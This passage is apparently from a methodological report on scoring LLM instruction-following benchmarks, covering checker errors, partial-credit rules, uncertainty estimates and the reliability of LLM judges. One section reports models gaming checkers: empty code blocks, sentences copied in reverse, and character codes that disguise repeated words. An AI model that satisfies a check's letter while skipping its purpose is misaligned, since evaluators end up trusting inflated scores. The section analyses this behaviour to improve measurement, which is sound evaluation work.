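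Combined constraints make this worse, because IFEval's code tests each constraint separately against all eight versions. Suppose a request asks for at least 50 words and no commas:

| Version | Words | Commas | Meets both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 55 | 1 | no |
| Without the first line | 45 | 0 | no |

The loose check passes both constraints because the full response meets the length requirement and the shortened one meets the comma rule, even though neither version meets both. A better loose check would require one version to meet every constraint.

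A benchmark can avoid most of these problems by restricting the task. Kutomanov's word-replacement test has only one correct answer, so the program needs no rule for what counts as a sentence or whether a list is prose. But the test can't measure how well a model follows constraints while writing something useful.

### Answers that pass without doing what was meant

The false failures above make a model look worse than it is. A checker can also make a model look better than it is, by passing an answer that satisfies the letter of a constraint but not its purpose. In CSE, 82.4% of the passes on the constraint requiring a set number of code blocks came from empty blocks. The share ranged from 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The paper describes the check as requiring non-empty blocks, so the program evidently differs from its description.

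Models passed this constraint 67% of the time on average. Rejecting the empty blocks would reduce that to about 12%. The rate would probably be higher than 12% if the instruction had asked for content, because models might then have supplied some. It's also hard to say what code belongs in a short essay about renewable energy, so an empty block may be the most sensible response.

A model can also take a shortcut by copying its own sentences. Llama 3.1 405B did this on a task that asked for seven sentences whose lengths read the same forwards and backwards, which Claude Opus 4.7 narrowly failed. Llama wrote four sentences and then repeated the first three in reverse order, so it passed with word counts of 13, 14, 27, 57, 27, 14 and 13. Copying of this kind accounted for 19.4% of all passes on the constraint and 83.3% of Llama 3.1 405B's.

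Rarer tricks included replacing letters with character codes (ten times) so that repeated words looked different to the program. Six answers satisfied two supposedly contradictory rules by using only two sentences, a short one followed by a long one. One rule required sentence lengths to move steadily in one direction, and the other required short and long sentences to alternate.

Adding a rule, such as a ban on repeated sentences, can block the shortcut, but it also changes the task and may make other constraints in a combined test harder to meet. A designer who only wants to know how often models take the shortcut can count those answers separately and leave the main score unchanged.

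### How to audit a checker

COLLIE's users can test individual verdicts with the `check` function described in *Official Implementation of "COLLIE"*. Testing only the source texts would reveal little, though. The program obtained the targets by measuring those texts, so a sentence with 11 ordinary words will pass as having 15. An audit needs answers that a person has counted independently:

1. Write a few answers for each constraint type that should pass and a few that should fail. Include values exactly at the limit, such as a six-letter word for "less than six".
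2. Add harmless features to the correct answers, such as an abbreviation, a contraction, dialogue, bold text or a table. Investigate every verdict that changes.
3. Count missing tags, refusals and cut-off responses for each model, and publish those counts with the scores.
4. Read random samples of both passes and failures. Near misses are a good place to find faults, but they can't give the overall error rate.
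5. Score all the answers again with a second reasonable way of splitting text, and report how far the full pass rates and the ranking change.
6. After correcting a fault, rescore the stored responses of every model, not only those of the model that revealed it.

The random samples need to be fairly large. If a reviewer finds no errors in 300 random verdicts, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a checker could reject 11% of perfect answers to tasks with twelve constraints. The early CSE audit reports complete agreement between the program and a language model on 300 samples, but about 7% of all the program's verdicts were doubtful, so a random sample of that size should have contained about 20 of them. Either the sample left out the known faults or the model missed them.

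## How should an answer that meets only some constraints be scored?

Suppose two models answer the same tasks, and each task has three constraints. Model A meets two of the three constraints in every answer. Model B meets all three in two-thirds of its answers and none in the rest.

| Model | Answers meeting all 3 | Answers meeting 2 | Answers meeting 0 | Per-constraint pass rate | Full pass rate |
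|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| B | 67% | 0% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

The per-constraint rate is the same for models A and B, although anyone who needs finished answers would choose B. But the full pass rate gives A the same zero as a model that misses every constraint in every answer, even if A's answers need only a small correction.

### The share of requirements met

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. Its decomposed requirements following ratio (DRFR) is the share of all these questions answered yes. This is the per-constraint pass rate applied to requirements of any kind, including content and tone.

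One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. The answer is scored with eight yes-or-no questions. If one review has two sentences and the summary has three, but everything else is right, the answer scores 6/8, or 75%. It would score the same if all ten reviews had two sentences, because a single deviation is enough to change a yes to a no.

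People agree more when they judge requirements separately. Qin and colleagues had three experts rate five models' responses to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with DRFR. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement on which of two models did better was 0.284 for overall scores and 0.532 for DRFR. Some of that gain may have come from the order, since the experts had already studied the responses before they used DRFR.

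DRFR pools all the questions, so an instruction with many requirements counts for more. InFoBench's hard set has half of the instructions but 69% of the questions. *CFBench* (2024) also reports a per-constraint rate, but calculates it for each instruction and then averages across instructions. If a model meets both constraints in one instruction and four of eight in another, pooling gives 60% and averaging by instruction gives 75%.

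The weighting of a benchmark's sets can alone change a ranking. Claude 2.1 came third of six models on InFoBench with 86.4%, thanks to a strong result on the hard set. If the benchmark's two sets were weighted by their number of instructions, it would score 85.4% and come fifth.

### Consecutive passes

FollowBench gives each request in five versions, with one to five constraints. Jiang and colleagues count how many versions in a row a model fully passes, starting with the shortest. If $S_n$ is 1 when the model passes the version with $n$ constraints and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one series is equivalent to

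$$S_1+S_1S_2+S_1S_2S_3+S_1S_2S_3S_4+S_1S_2S_3S_4S_5.$$

The consistent satisfaction levels score, or CSL, is the number of versions a model passes before its first failure, averaged over all series. In a series of five versions, a model that fails only the third scores 2. A model that passes the first three and fails the last two scores 3, although it passed fewer versions.

The rule works best if a model that fails a short list of constraints also fails the longer ones. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4's failures carried over to later versions only 42.2% of the time. Based on its full pass rates, it passed an average of about 3.7 versions per series, but its CSL was 3.3.

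An average of 3.3 can't establish an upper limit of about three constraints, although Jiang and colleagues interpret it that way. A model would also score 3.3 if it passed all five versions in 66% of series and failed the first version in the rest.

### Credit that depends on another constraint

In ComplexBench, some constraints matter only if the answer has met others. Wen and colleagues therefore give credit for a requirement $q$ only if the answer also meets every requirement in the set $\text{Dep}(q)$ that it depends on:

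$$r'_q=r_q\prod_{p\in\text{Dep}(q)}r_p.$$

Here $r_q$ is 1 if the answer meets $q$ when judged alone, and 0 if it doesn't. The final score is DRFR, calculated from the adjusted values $r'_q$.

Suppose a user asks for a titled description of the "Mona Lisa". If the painting contains an animal, the description should be in English. Otherwise it should be in Chinese, have three sentences and give the year. A model writes three sentences in English, with a title and the year:

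| Requirement | Judged alone | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Has a title | met | met |
| Follows the correct branch | not met | not met |
| Has three sentences | met | no credit |
| Gives the year | met | no credit |
| Score | 75% | 25% |

The lower score seems fairer here, because the model followed the wrong instructions. The rule can be too harsh on sequences, where each requirement of a later step depends on all the requirements of the step before. If a user asks for a summary of at most 50 words and then a French translation, even a perfect translation gets no credit if the summary has 51 words.

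Wen and colleagues compared the scores with human preferences on 500 pairs of responses. Agreement was 61.4% with dependencies and 57.4% without. This difference of 20 pairs is modest support for the rule.

A stricter test for conditional tasks gives a model credit only if it passes every variant of a task. A model that always follows the first of two branches could pass half of the variants, but it would get no credit under this test. In 2024, GPT-4 passed every variant of 14.9% of the tasks that had conditions inside other conditions.

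### Credit for near misses

The rules so far treat each constraint as met or not met. CSE's programs also calculate a continuous score from 0 to 1 for how close an answer came. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* gives the example of 48 words against a target of 50, which earns about 0.96. That fits the formula

$$s=1-\frac{|n-t|}{t},$$

where $n$ is the number of words and $t$ is the target.

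These scores aren't comparable between constraint types. Claude Opus 4.7 nearly met the constraint on mirrored sentence lengths, with two of three pairs each off by one word, but it scored 0.33 because only one pair matched. An error of two words therefore lowers the score by 0.04 on one constraint and by 0.67 on mirrored sentence lengths.

Models can also get a high continuous score on a constraint they often fail. They avoided repeating any word in only 28.4% of cases, but their average continuous score on that constraint was 78.6%. They avoided a banned letter in about half of cases, but their average continuous score was over 99%.

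The CSE paper treats a large gap between the two figures as a sign that a model understands a constraint but can't maintain it. That conclusion is doubtful for a banned letter. About 4% of the letters in English text are "d", so if the score is the share of letters that comply, an essay written without regard to a ban on "d" would still score about 96%.

The gap has some diagnostic value. Across the 36 constraint types, those with larger gaps tended to lose more of their pass rate as lists got longer, with a correlation of −0.58. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) uses a coarser option, labeling each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no".

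### Strict scoring or partial credit?

Strict scoring suits answers that will be used as they are. If a program expects five items in valid JSON, it can't use five items in broken JSON. The full pass rate also doesn't depend on how a designer divides up the task, as long as the same conditions must hold. The COLLIE answer that scored 67% under one division and 50% under another failed strict scoring under both.

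But on long lists of constraints, strict scores hardly separate weaker models. With twelve constraints, the average full pass rate in CSE was 1.4%, so most models must have been close to zero. Their per-constraint rates still differed widely, from 36.3% for Llama 3.1 70B to 11.8% for Kimi K2.6.

Partial credit can also show a developer what to fix. If a model misses only the word limit, a length check and a retry might fix the problem. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that edit PowerPoint slides, gives partial credit to an agent that adds the right circle to a diagram but puts it in the wrong place. The same attempt would score zero under a rule that requires every critical step.

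The full pass rate is the better main figure for someone choosing a model whose answers will be used unedited. The per-constraint rate, broken down by constraint type, is more useful for improving a model.

### How the rule changes the ranking

CSE ranks its 15 models quite differently depending on the score. Here are seven of them, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | Full pass rate | Per-constraint rate | Continuous score |
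|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% (1) | 79.8% (1) | 87.2% (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.6% (2) | 67.0% (2) | 80.7% (2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% (3) | 42.1% (11) | 58.8% (11) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 23.2% (6) | 35.6% (12) | 58.5% (12) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% (7) | 22.4% (14) | 47.1% (14) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.3% (9) | 49.4% (5) | 75.8% (5) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.4% (12) | 46.4% (6) | 74.6% (6) |

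Gemini resembles model B and Llama resembles model A, but this doesn't mean Gemini is especially good at combining constraints. Its missing answer tags, like GPT-5.4 Pro's refusals, lower the per-constraint rate much more than the full pass rate.

The averaging also contributes, because CSE's per-constraint rate gives a task with twelve constraints twelve times the weight of a task with one, while its full pass rate weights them equally. The per-constraint rate therefore penalises models that do badly on long lists of constraints, as Gemini did. Giving each list length from one to twelve equal weight would raise Gemini's per-constraint rank from eleventh to ninth, and using only lengths one to eight would raise it to fifth.

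The same mismatch helps explain DeepSeek's identical rates. If tasks are weighted equally, the two rates can be equal on the same set of tasks only if every answer meets all of its constraints or none. The CSE paper attributes the equality to missing tags, which do produce such answers, but the extra weight on long lists also lowers the per-constraint rate.

The paper tries the geometric mean of the two rates as a compromise. Gemini scores $\sqrt{42.1\times39.4}$, or 40.7, and ranks fourth. The paper acknowledges that this measure mostly rewards models whose missing tags lowered both rates.

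Rankings don't always depend on the scoring formula. In *LabInstruct* (2026), a benchmark for generated videos of laboratory procedures, alternative formulas changed the scores more than the order of the models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also keep their ranks in CSE under all of these rules.

### Should some constraints count for more?

If all constraints have equal weight, writing a poem instead of a letter is penalized no more than making the letter slightly too long. In *TOWER*, Ziems, Zhang and Jiang (2024) try to correct this by having GPT-4 Turbo arrange an instruction's requirements in a tree, with basic requirements at the top and the details that modify them underneath. A requirement at depth $d$ has weight $1/d$.

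Suppose a request has one requirement at depth 1 (the answer must be a letter), with a weight of 1, and three at depth 2 (it must suit a parent writing to a child, be warm and stay under 100 words), with a weight of 0.5 each. The weights add up to 2.5. A letter that breaks only the word limit scores $2/2.5$, or 80%, while a poem that meets the other three requirements scores $1.5/2.5$, or 60%. With equal weights, both would score 75%.

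The tree's weights had an average correlation of 0.72 with four students' rankings of the requirements by importance. The students' correlation with one another was 0.74. Importance scores from 1 to 5 assigned by the same language model reached 0.28. This is a fairer comparison than the one Ziems and colleagues make with equal weights, which reached −0.02. Equal weights don't rank anything, so a figure near zero is unsurprising.

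The weights reordered the models. Llama-3-70B fell from second to fourth of seven, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from fifth to third.

Another approach is to make some requirements compulsory. *CFBench* divides them into primary and secondary ones. Missing any primary requirement gives a score of zero. Otherwise, if $A$ is the share of secondary requirements met, the score is

$$0.5+0.5A,$$

and the answer passes if this exceeds 0.8. An answer that meets every primary requirement and two of three secondary ones scores 0.83 and passes. With one of two secondary requirements, it scores 0.75 and fails. CFBench bases the threshold on user feedback, but other users may tolerate different errors.

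Weighting constraints makes most sense when the task has an obvious purpose, as a letter does. COLLIE's requests have no purpose beyond their constraints, so there is little basis for deciding whether a constraint on the third word matters more than one on the number of sentences. Also reporting unweighted results lets readers see how much the weights changed the scores.

### How uncertain is a score?

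Results for constraints in the same answer are not independent, so treating them as separate trials can give the wrong standard error. Suppose models A and B each write 300 answers with three constraints per answer, and each model meets 67% of its 900 constraints. Treating the 900 results as independent would give each model a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. But B always meets either all three constraints in an answer or none, so it has only 300 independent results and a standard error of 2.7 points. A's standard error is zero because it meets exactly two of the three constraints in every answer.

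A correction called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) explains in a study of cultural values in language models, covers both cases. If results in the same answer have a correlation of $\rho$, and each answer has $k$ constraints, the variance changes by a factor of

$$1+\rho(k-1).$$

The factor is 3 for B, where $\rho$ is 1, and 0 for A, where $\rho$ is −0.5. With CSE's average correlation of 0.067 and ten constraints, the factor is 1.6, so the standard error is about 27% larger than the simple calculation gives.

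In practice, nobody needs to estimate $\rho$. If each task has equal weight, a researcher can calculate one score per task and then use

$$\text{standard error}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the task scores}}{\sqrt{\text{number of tasks}}}.$$

For a pooled rate, the researcher can repeatedly draw whole tasks at random and recalculate the rate each time. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, supports this resampling.

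Repeated answers to one prompt should also be grouped when calculating the standard error, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out for language-model tests generally. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, has 200 attempts per model in each setting, eight at each of 25 tasks. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error would be 3.5 points if all 200 attempts were independent, and 10 points if the eight attempts at a task always had the same result. Answers to COLLIE's repeated prompts need to be grouped in the same way.

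Small subsets can be very uncertain even with one answer per task. FollowBench's mixed set has 17 prompts for each number of constraints. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{17}}\approx0.12,$$

or 12 points, so a 95% interval would extend roughly 24 points in each direction. FollowBench's overall averages are steadier, but not enough to explain small movements. GPT-4's full pass rate rose from 70.8% with three constraints to 73.9% with four, and each figure has a standard error of nearly four points.

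The usual formula also fails when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model passes all 17 prompts, its estimated standard error is zero, even though a model with a true pass rate of 84% would pass all 17 about 5% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars based on the normal distribution for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

Comparing many models also produces false differences. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would find about five differences on average. Bank-World adjusts for its 24 comparisons, and with that adjustment all the differences between models in its multi-turn setting are inconclusive.

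### What to publish with the scores

Readers need both pass rates for each number of constraints, with the number of tasks behind each figure. A short table of how many answers missed zero, one, two or more constraints would immediately separate model A from model B. A report should also state:

- whether the average gives equal weight to constraints, tasks or categories;
- any weights, dependencies or compulsory requirements, with the unweighted result beside them;
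- how it scored refusals, missing tags and cut-off answers;
- how many answers the model gave to each prompt, and whether the error bars treat them as a group.

The most useful data to release is a table of every verdict, with one row for each constraint in each answer and a label for the task. Other researchers could then calculate either pass rate, apply their own weights and estimate standard errors without running the models again. They would also need the answers to calculate continuous scores.

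## How far can a language model be trusted as the judge?

A program can count the sentences in the harbour paragraph, but it can't tell whether the paragraph sounds hopeful, suits a nine-year-old or describes a harbour at night. Most benchmarks leave such constraints to an LLM judge.

The judge usually receives the request, the answer and one yes-or-no question per constraint, such as "Does the paragraph keep a hopeful tone?" A benchmark can ask each question in a separate call or ask them all at once, which is cheaper. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that asking everything at once lowered the accuracy of a judge called Luna by only half a point, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.8. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which covers research and coding tasks, finds that checking criteria in batches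 lowers accuracy. Designers who want the cheaper method should therefore test it on their own judge and tasks.

### A judge compared with programs

Harada and colleagues scored the same ManyIFEval answers with programs and with GPT-4o as the judge. Programs make mistakes too, but most of ManyIFEval's constraints are simple enough for the programs to be a reasonable reference.

| | Five constraints | Ten constraints |
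|---|---|---|
| Full pass rate according to the programs | 57.4% | 21.3% |
| Full pass rate according to GPT-4o | 81.5% | 65.7% |

The true rate fell by 36 points between five and ten constraints, but the judged rate fell by 16, so a researcher relying on this judge would have missed more than half of the decline.

The judge must have passed at least 56% of the faulty answers at both constraint counts, and more if it also rejected some correct ones. The gap is wider at ten constraints because there were more faulty answers to pass. The true rates match GPT-4o's results on ManyIFEval, so the model was apparently grading its own answers, which may have made it more lenient.

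Fairly small errors on single constraints could produce this gap. Suppose an answer meets each of its $k$ constraints with probability $p$, and the judge never rejects a constraint that the answer meets but wrongly passes a share $f$ of the violated ones. If the verdicts are independent, the judged full pass rate is

$$\left[p+(1-p)f\right]^k.$$

GPT-4o's answers met 85% of the constraints in lists of ten, which gives a full pass rate of 20% under the product rule. To report a full pass rate of 65.7%, the judge would have to pass about 96% of the constraints. It would be wrong on only 11% of its verdicts, but the full pass rate would be about three times too high. For lists of five, the judge would also have to pass 96% of the constraints, against a true rate of 89%. A judge that caught two-thirds of the violations in lists of ten would be wrong on 5% of its verdicts and would still report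 a full pass rate of about 35%.

This is only an illustration, because GPT-4o may have judged each answer as a whole rather than checking each constraint separately. But it shows why a judge's accuracy on single constraints is a poor predictor of the full pass rates it will produce.

### High accuracy with missed violations

Most answers meet most of their constraints, so a judge can be right most of the time without being good at finding violations. *MCJudgeBench*, from May 2026, illustrates this. It has 141 requests from InFoBench and ComplexBench, with 653 constraints. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the answers, because a stronger one would have made too few mistakes to test the judges. People labelled 555 constraints as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as not met, and each judge had to choose from the same three labels.

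The simplest measure is the share of verdicts that match the human labels. The benchmark also reports an F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the cases with a given label and is usually right when it uses that label. Averaging F1 over the three labels gives the macro-F1, in which the 33 partly met constraints count as much as the 555 met ones. The table adds an imaginary judge that always answers "yes":

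| Judge | Correct verdicts | Macro-F1 | Constraints with changing verdicts over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.60 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 85.3% | 0.53 | 24.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 84.8% | 0.60 | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.64 | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 82.2% | 0.59 | 2.9% |
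| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.9% | 0.62 | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.44 | 35.4% |

Only three of the 11 judge settings in the benchmark gave more correct verdicts than the imaginary judge, the best by less than a point. The real judges are still much more useful, as their macro-F1 shows, because they find violations. But they also mark enough met constraints as violated to cancel the gain in correct verdicts.

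The judges did worst on partly met constraints, which most of them labelled "yes" more often than "partial". For example, if a request asks for five reasons with an example each and the answer gives only four examples, a judge may well pass it. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports the same pattern. Its judge agreed with people on 89.4% of 480 checklist items, and in 41.2% of the disagreements it tended to pass an item that the answer met only in part. This matters a great deal for a full pass rate, which counts a partly met constraint as failed.

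*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 of 0.91 on constraints that the answer met and 0.68 on those that it violated. People scored 0.92 and 0.74, so some of the difficulty lies in the constraints themselves. Weaker judges did much worse on violations, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.34. Constraints on style and on the user's situation, which are the main reason for using a judge, were harder to verify than objective ones.

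The same test found that judges were less accurate when instructions had more constraints and when the answers were better. A judge that was adequate for 2024 models may therefore be less adequate for newer ones, whose mistakes are rarer and probably subtler.

### Does the same judge give the same verdict twice?

*MCJudgeBench* also measures consistency by having each judge grade every answer five times with some randomness in its output. The last column of the table shows how many constraints received more than one label. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, any two runs differed on 2.5% of constraints. If those differences were independent, two runs would disagree on at least one constraint in about 22% of answers with ten constraints.

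The benchmark then removed the randomness and instead reordered the constraints, listed them in another format or moved the sections of the judge's prompt. These changes should not affect any verdict, but they altered between 2.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 10.5% (Llama 3.2 3B) of verdicts. They corrected errors about as often as they introduced them.

*MCJudgeBench* tested four judges with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised the macro-F1 of all four. But it made three of them less consistent between runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5's share of unstable constraints rose from 2.9% to 14.1%. Consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy, though, because a judge can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, like the imaginary one in the table.

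Taking a majority vote over several runs of the judge reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that voting helped consistently, but less with each added vote.

### The effect of the prompt and the judge model

Jiang and colleagues checked FollowBench's judge, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, against three experts on 100 answers. They used the experts' majority vote on whether each answer met all its constraints. The judge's agreement with that vote depended heavily on its prompt:

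| What the prompt contained | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Every version of the request, from no constraints to the full list | 88% |
| The same prompt without the earlier versions | 79% |
| A general request to rate the answer's quality, with scores above 5 counted as a pass | 67% |

The first prompt helps the judge because each version differs from the previous one by a single constraint, which shows exactly what to check. General quality ratings probably do poorly because a fluent and helpful answer can earn a seven out of ten even if it exceeds a word limit.

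Jiang and colleagues report that the judge agreed with the experts' majority vote 88% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 85% of the time. This doesn't show that the judge was better than an expert. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual experts' mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single expert, and with 100 answers the 88% has a margin of error of about six points. The overall agreement rate also doesn't show whether the judge was too lenient or too strict.

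The choice of judge model also matters. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, the default judge for the conversation benchmark MultiChallenge, frequently gave wrong scores. OpenAI found that o3-mini, a reasoning model, graded significantly more accurately on the samples it inspected, but it published no error rates. GPT-5's score of 69.6% comes from the o3-mini judge, so comparing it with a score from the default judge could be misleading.

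*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used an even smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, and asked it about one constraint at a time. The judge's agreement with a human annotator was 0.82, compared with 0.94 between two people. The paper describes this as highly reliable, but the difference would matter for full pass rates.

### Three judges on the same answers

Xu and colleagues had three judges grade the same saved answers from 14 models to ComplexIF's rubric tasks. The judges differed much more on how good the models were than on which ones were better:

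| Judge | Average full pass rate, 14 models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.1% | 82.0% | 76.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.3% | 74.2% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.2% | 73.3% | 71.7% | 56.8% |

The highest and lowest scores that different judges gave the same model were 7.1 points apart on average and 8.7 at most. But the judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. The correlation between any two judges' rankings was at least 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order.

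Agreement on single criteria was weaker than it first appears. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the closest pair, gave the same verdict on 94.5% of the criteria that went to a judge. Both passed about 90% of them, however, so they would have agreed on roughly 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

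It is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs of judges scored between 0.53 and 0.64.

Noisy verdicts can still produce stable rankings because each model's score combines verdicts from 1,471 tasks. Random errors mostly cancel out over that many tasks, and a lenient judge raises every model's score by a similar amount. The models' three-judge averages also ranged widely, from 53.0% to 76.5%, so a shift of a few points rarely changed their order.

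The judges' disagreements do matter for models with similar scores. Claude Opus 4.6 placed Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.8 points, while the other two judges placed Gemini ahead by 1.5 and 3.6 points, so these results don't clearly show which model is better.

A judge may also favour certain models. Xu and colleagues checked GPT-OSS 120B for this and found that it scored its own answers 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did on average. But its scores for two unrelated weak models were higher by an even larger margin, and its scores for the strongest models were lower, so it seems to have used a narrower range of scores rather than favoured itself.

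The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 is less reassuring. It scored the average model 5.3 points higher than the other judges did, but the gap was 8.3 points for its own answers and 8.0 for those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the third-largest gap, at 6.6 points, just ahead of an unrelated model, Gemma 4 12B. The Claude models might write answers that benefit more from a lenient reading, so this doesn't prove favouritism. But a benchmark that used only this judge would give its own model family an advantage, even though the cause is uncertain. Averaging over three judges, as Xu and colleagues do, reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

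None of this shows that any of the three judges is right. They could all overlook the same violations, and comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal it. Detecting such shared errors requires human labels or, where possible, programs that check the constraints.

### Combining a judge with programs and logic

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, try to use the judge only where it is needed. Their system, NSVIF, works in four steps:

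1. A language model lists the constraints in the request and writes a logical formula that connects them.
2. The model sorts the constraints into those that code can check, such as a word count, and those that depend on meaning, such as tone.
3. It writes a short program for each constraint of the first kind and a question for an LLM judge for each of the second.
4. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, combines the results into one verdict.

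The formula is most useful for conditional requests. For the previous section's request to describe the "Mona Lisa", with $A$ for "the painting contains an animal", it would be

$$\text{title}\wedge(A\to\text{English})\wedge(\neg A\to(\text{Chinese}\wedge\text{three sentences}\wedge\text{year})).$$

The arrow means "if ... then" and $\neg$ means "not". When all the constraints apply at once, the solver only has to check that every result is true.

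To test the system, Su and colleagues built VIFBench, which has 820 answers to English writing tasks with two to ten constraints each. In 391 cases the answer meets every constraint, and in 429 it doesn't. The table compares methods that all use GPT-4.1. F1 here measures how well a method identifies the correct answers:

| Method | F1 | Faulty answers passed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
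| Plain judge | 69.1% | 347 of 429 | 2 of 391 |
| Judge with an automatically improved prompt | 67.1% | 41 of 429 | 173 of 391 |
| Three judge roles that debate the verdict | 78.9% | 117 of 429 | 60 of 391 |
| NSVIF without programs for single constraints | 84.0% | 81 of 429 | 49 of 391 |
| Full NSVIF | 94.8% | 23 of 429 | 18 of 391 |

The plain judge passed 81% of the faulty answers. Its F1 was 69.1%, compared with 65% for passing every answer. With the improved prompt, the judge passed fewer faulty answers but rejected more correct ones, so most of the errors were replaced rather than removed. Even without programs for single constraints, NSVIF scored about 15 points higher than the plain judge, and the programs added another 11.

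The size of the gain depends on the benchmark. Code can check eight of VIFBench's ten constraint types, and the other two, topic and tone, are the least subjective that Su and colleagues could find. NSVIF can only judge tone by asking a model, and 12 of its 18 wrong rejections came from constraints that depend on meaning. All 23 wrong passes occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the answer while copying it into the checking program, and the altered text met the constraints.

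The method also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o mini, NSVIF had an F1 of 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the plain judge, because the small model put at least one constraint in the wrong group in 508 of the 820 cases. For example, it would check whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

A benchmark designer can avoid much of this risk, because the constraints are known in advance and a person can write the programs that check them. ComplexIF's rubric tasks already use programs to check about a fifth of their criteria. *The Stability Trap* (2026) likewise recommends using code to check everything objective and judges only for matters such as tone.

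### Rankings and absolute claims

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a share $a$ of correct answers and wrongly passes a share $b$ of faulty ones. If the true full pass rate is $\theta$, the judged rate will on average be

$$b+(1-a-b)\,\theta.$$

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge that fails 10% of correct responses ($a=0.1$) and passes 30% of incorrect ones ($b=0.3$). It would score a model with a true rate of 40% at 54%, and one with a true rate of 60% at 66%. The better model would still come first, but its lead would shrink from 20 points to 12. For models with a true rate above 75%, the judge's scores would be too low instead of too high.

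The judge's ranking of two models is reliable only if $a$ and $b$ are about the same for both, and with combined constraints they may not be. A judge is more likely to pass a faulty answer by mistake if it has one violation than if it has three. Suppose one model misses exactly one of three constraints in every answer, while another meets all three in a third of its answers and none in the rest. Their true full pass rates are 0% and 33%. A judge that independently passed each violation half the time would score them at 50% and 42%, reversing their order.

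Judged scores therefore support ranking one model above another when the same judge, with the same prompt, has graded both and the gap is large. It helps if a second judge from another company ranks them in the same order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, and warns that even a modest bias can put the wrong model ahead when two models are close. Comparing scores across different numbers of constraints also needs care, since the judge's scores in ManyIFEval showed less than half of the decline.

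A judge that ranks models correctly may still rank single answers poorly. *IF-RewardBench* asked judges to order several answers from one model to the same instruction. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and 0 is no relationship to it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.61 and people scored 0.76. Errors can average out when a judge compares models over a thousand tasks, but someone who uses it to pick the best of several drafts can't rely on that.

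An absolute claim, such as "this model meets every constraint in 70% of its answers", requires human labels for a sample of the answers. The researcher estimates $a$ and $b$ from that sample and then corrects the score:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\text{judged rate}-b}{1-a-b}.$$

ManyIFEval gives a rough test of this. Assuming GPT-4o never rejected a correct answer, its results at five constraints imply that $b$ was 0.57. Correcting the judged 65.7% at ten constraints with this value gives 21.0%, close to the true 21.3%. The match may be partly luck, because $b$ could easily have changed with the number of constraints.

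The correction also makes the result less precise. With the judge in Lee and colleagues' example, a judged rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 33%. If the human-graded sample contained 100 correct and 100 faulty answers, the 95% interval would extend about ten points either side of 33%, however many answers the judge had graded.

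## Do the scores predict compliance with real instructions?

Most benchmarks that combine constraints use short prompts with fixed wording, and developers can train their models on the same types of constraint. Real users phrase the same request in many ways, and the standing instructions for a support bot or a coding assistant can run to thousands of words. A model that scores well may not follow instructions as well under these conditions.

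### The same request in other words

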